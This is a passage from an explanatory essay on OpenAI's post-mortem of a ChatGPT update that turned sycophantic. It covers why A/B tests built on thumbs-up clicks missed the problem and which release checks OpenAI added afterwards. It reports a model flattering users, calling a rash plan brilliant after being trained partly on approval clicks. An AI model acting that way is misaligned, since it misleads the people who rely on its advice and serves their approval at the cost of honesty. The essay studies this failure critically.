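OpenAI's post-mortem cannot establish the cause as Meta's experiment did, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which strongly suggests that the update was responsible but does not show which part of it. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the thumbs data by training a second version that differed only in leaving it out, then randomly assigning users to one of the two versions. Its account reports no such comparison. OpenAI also wrote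 the account itself, a week after a public embarrassment, and chose what to include.

Post-mortems can reveal problems that an A/B test misses. OpenAI's test was randomised, and nothing suggests that its results were wrong. Users probably did prefer the new version during the trial. The test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use, none of which shows whether an answer was honest. A model trained partly on thumbs-up clicks should also do well in a test that counts them. People found the fault only by reading the conversations and looking back at what the company had failed to measure.

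The failure also shows that user satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit. A user can click the thumbs-up button seconds after ChatGPT calls their rash plan brilliant, but the consequences may take weeks to appear, and the button doesn't record them. OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Benefit is easier to measure in a code editor, because the program soon runs or fails. For personal advice, a company would need to ask people again later or measure some outcome outside the conversation, and even then a person might not know what would have happened with better advice.

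OpenAI said that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could stop future releases, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgements. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes give more influence to the judgement of people who examine the model closely before release, rather than to users' combined clicks.

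OpenAI was still working on the problem more than a year later. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.
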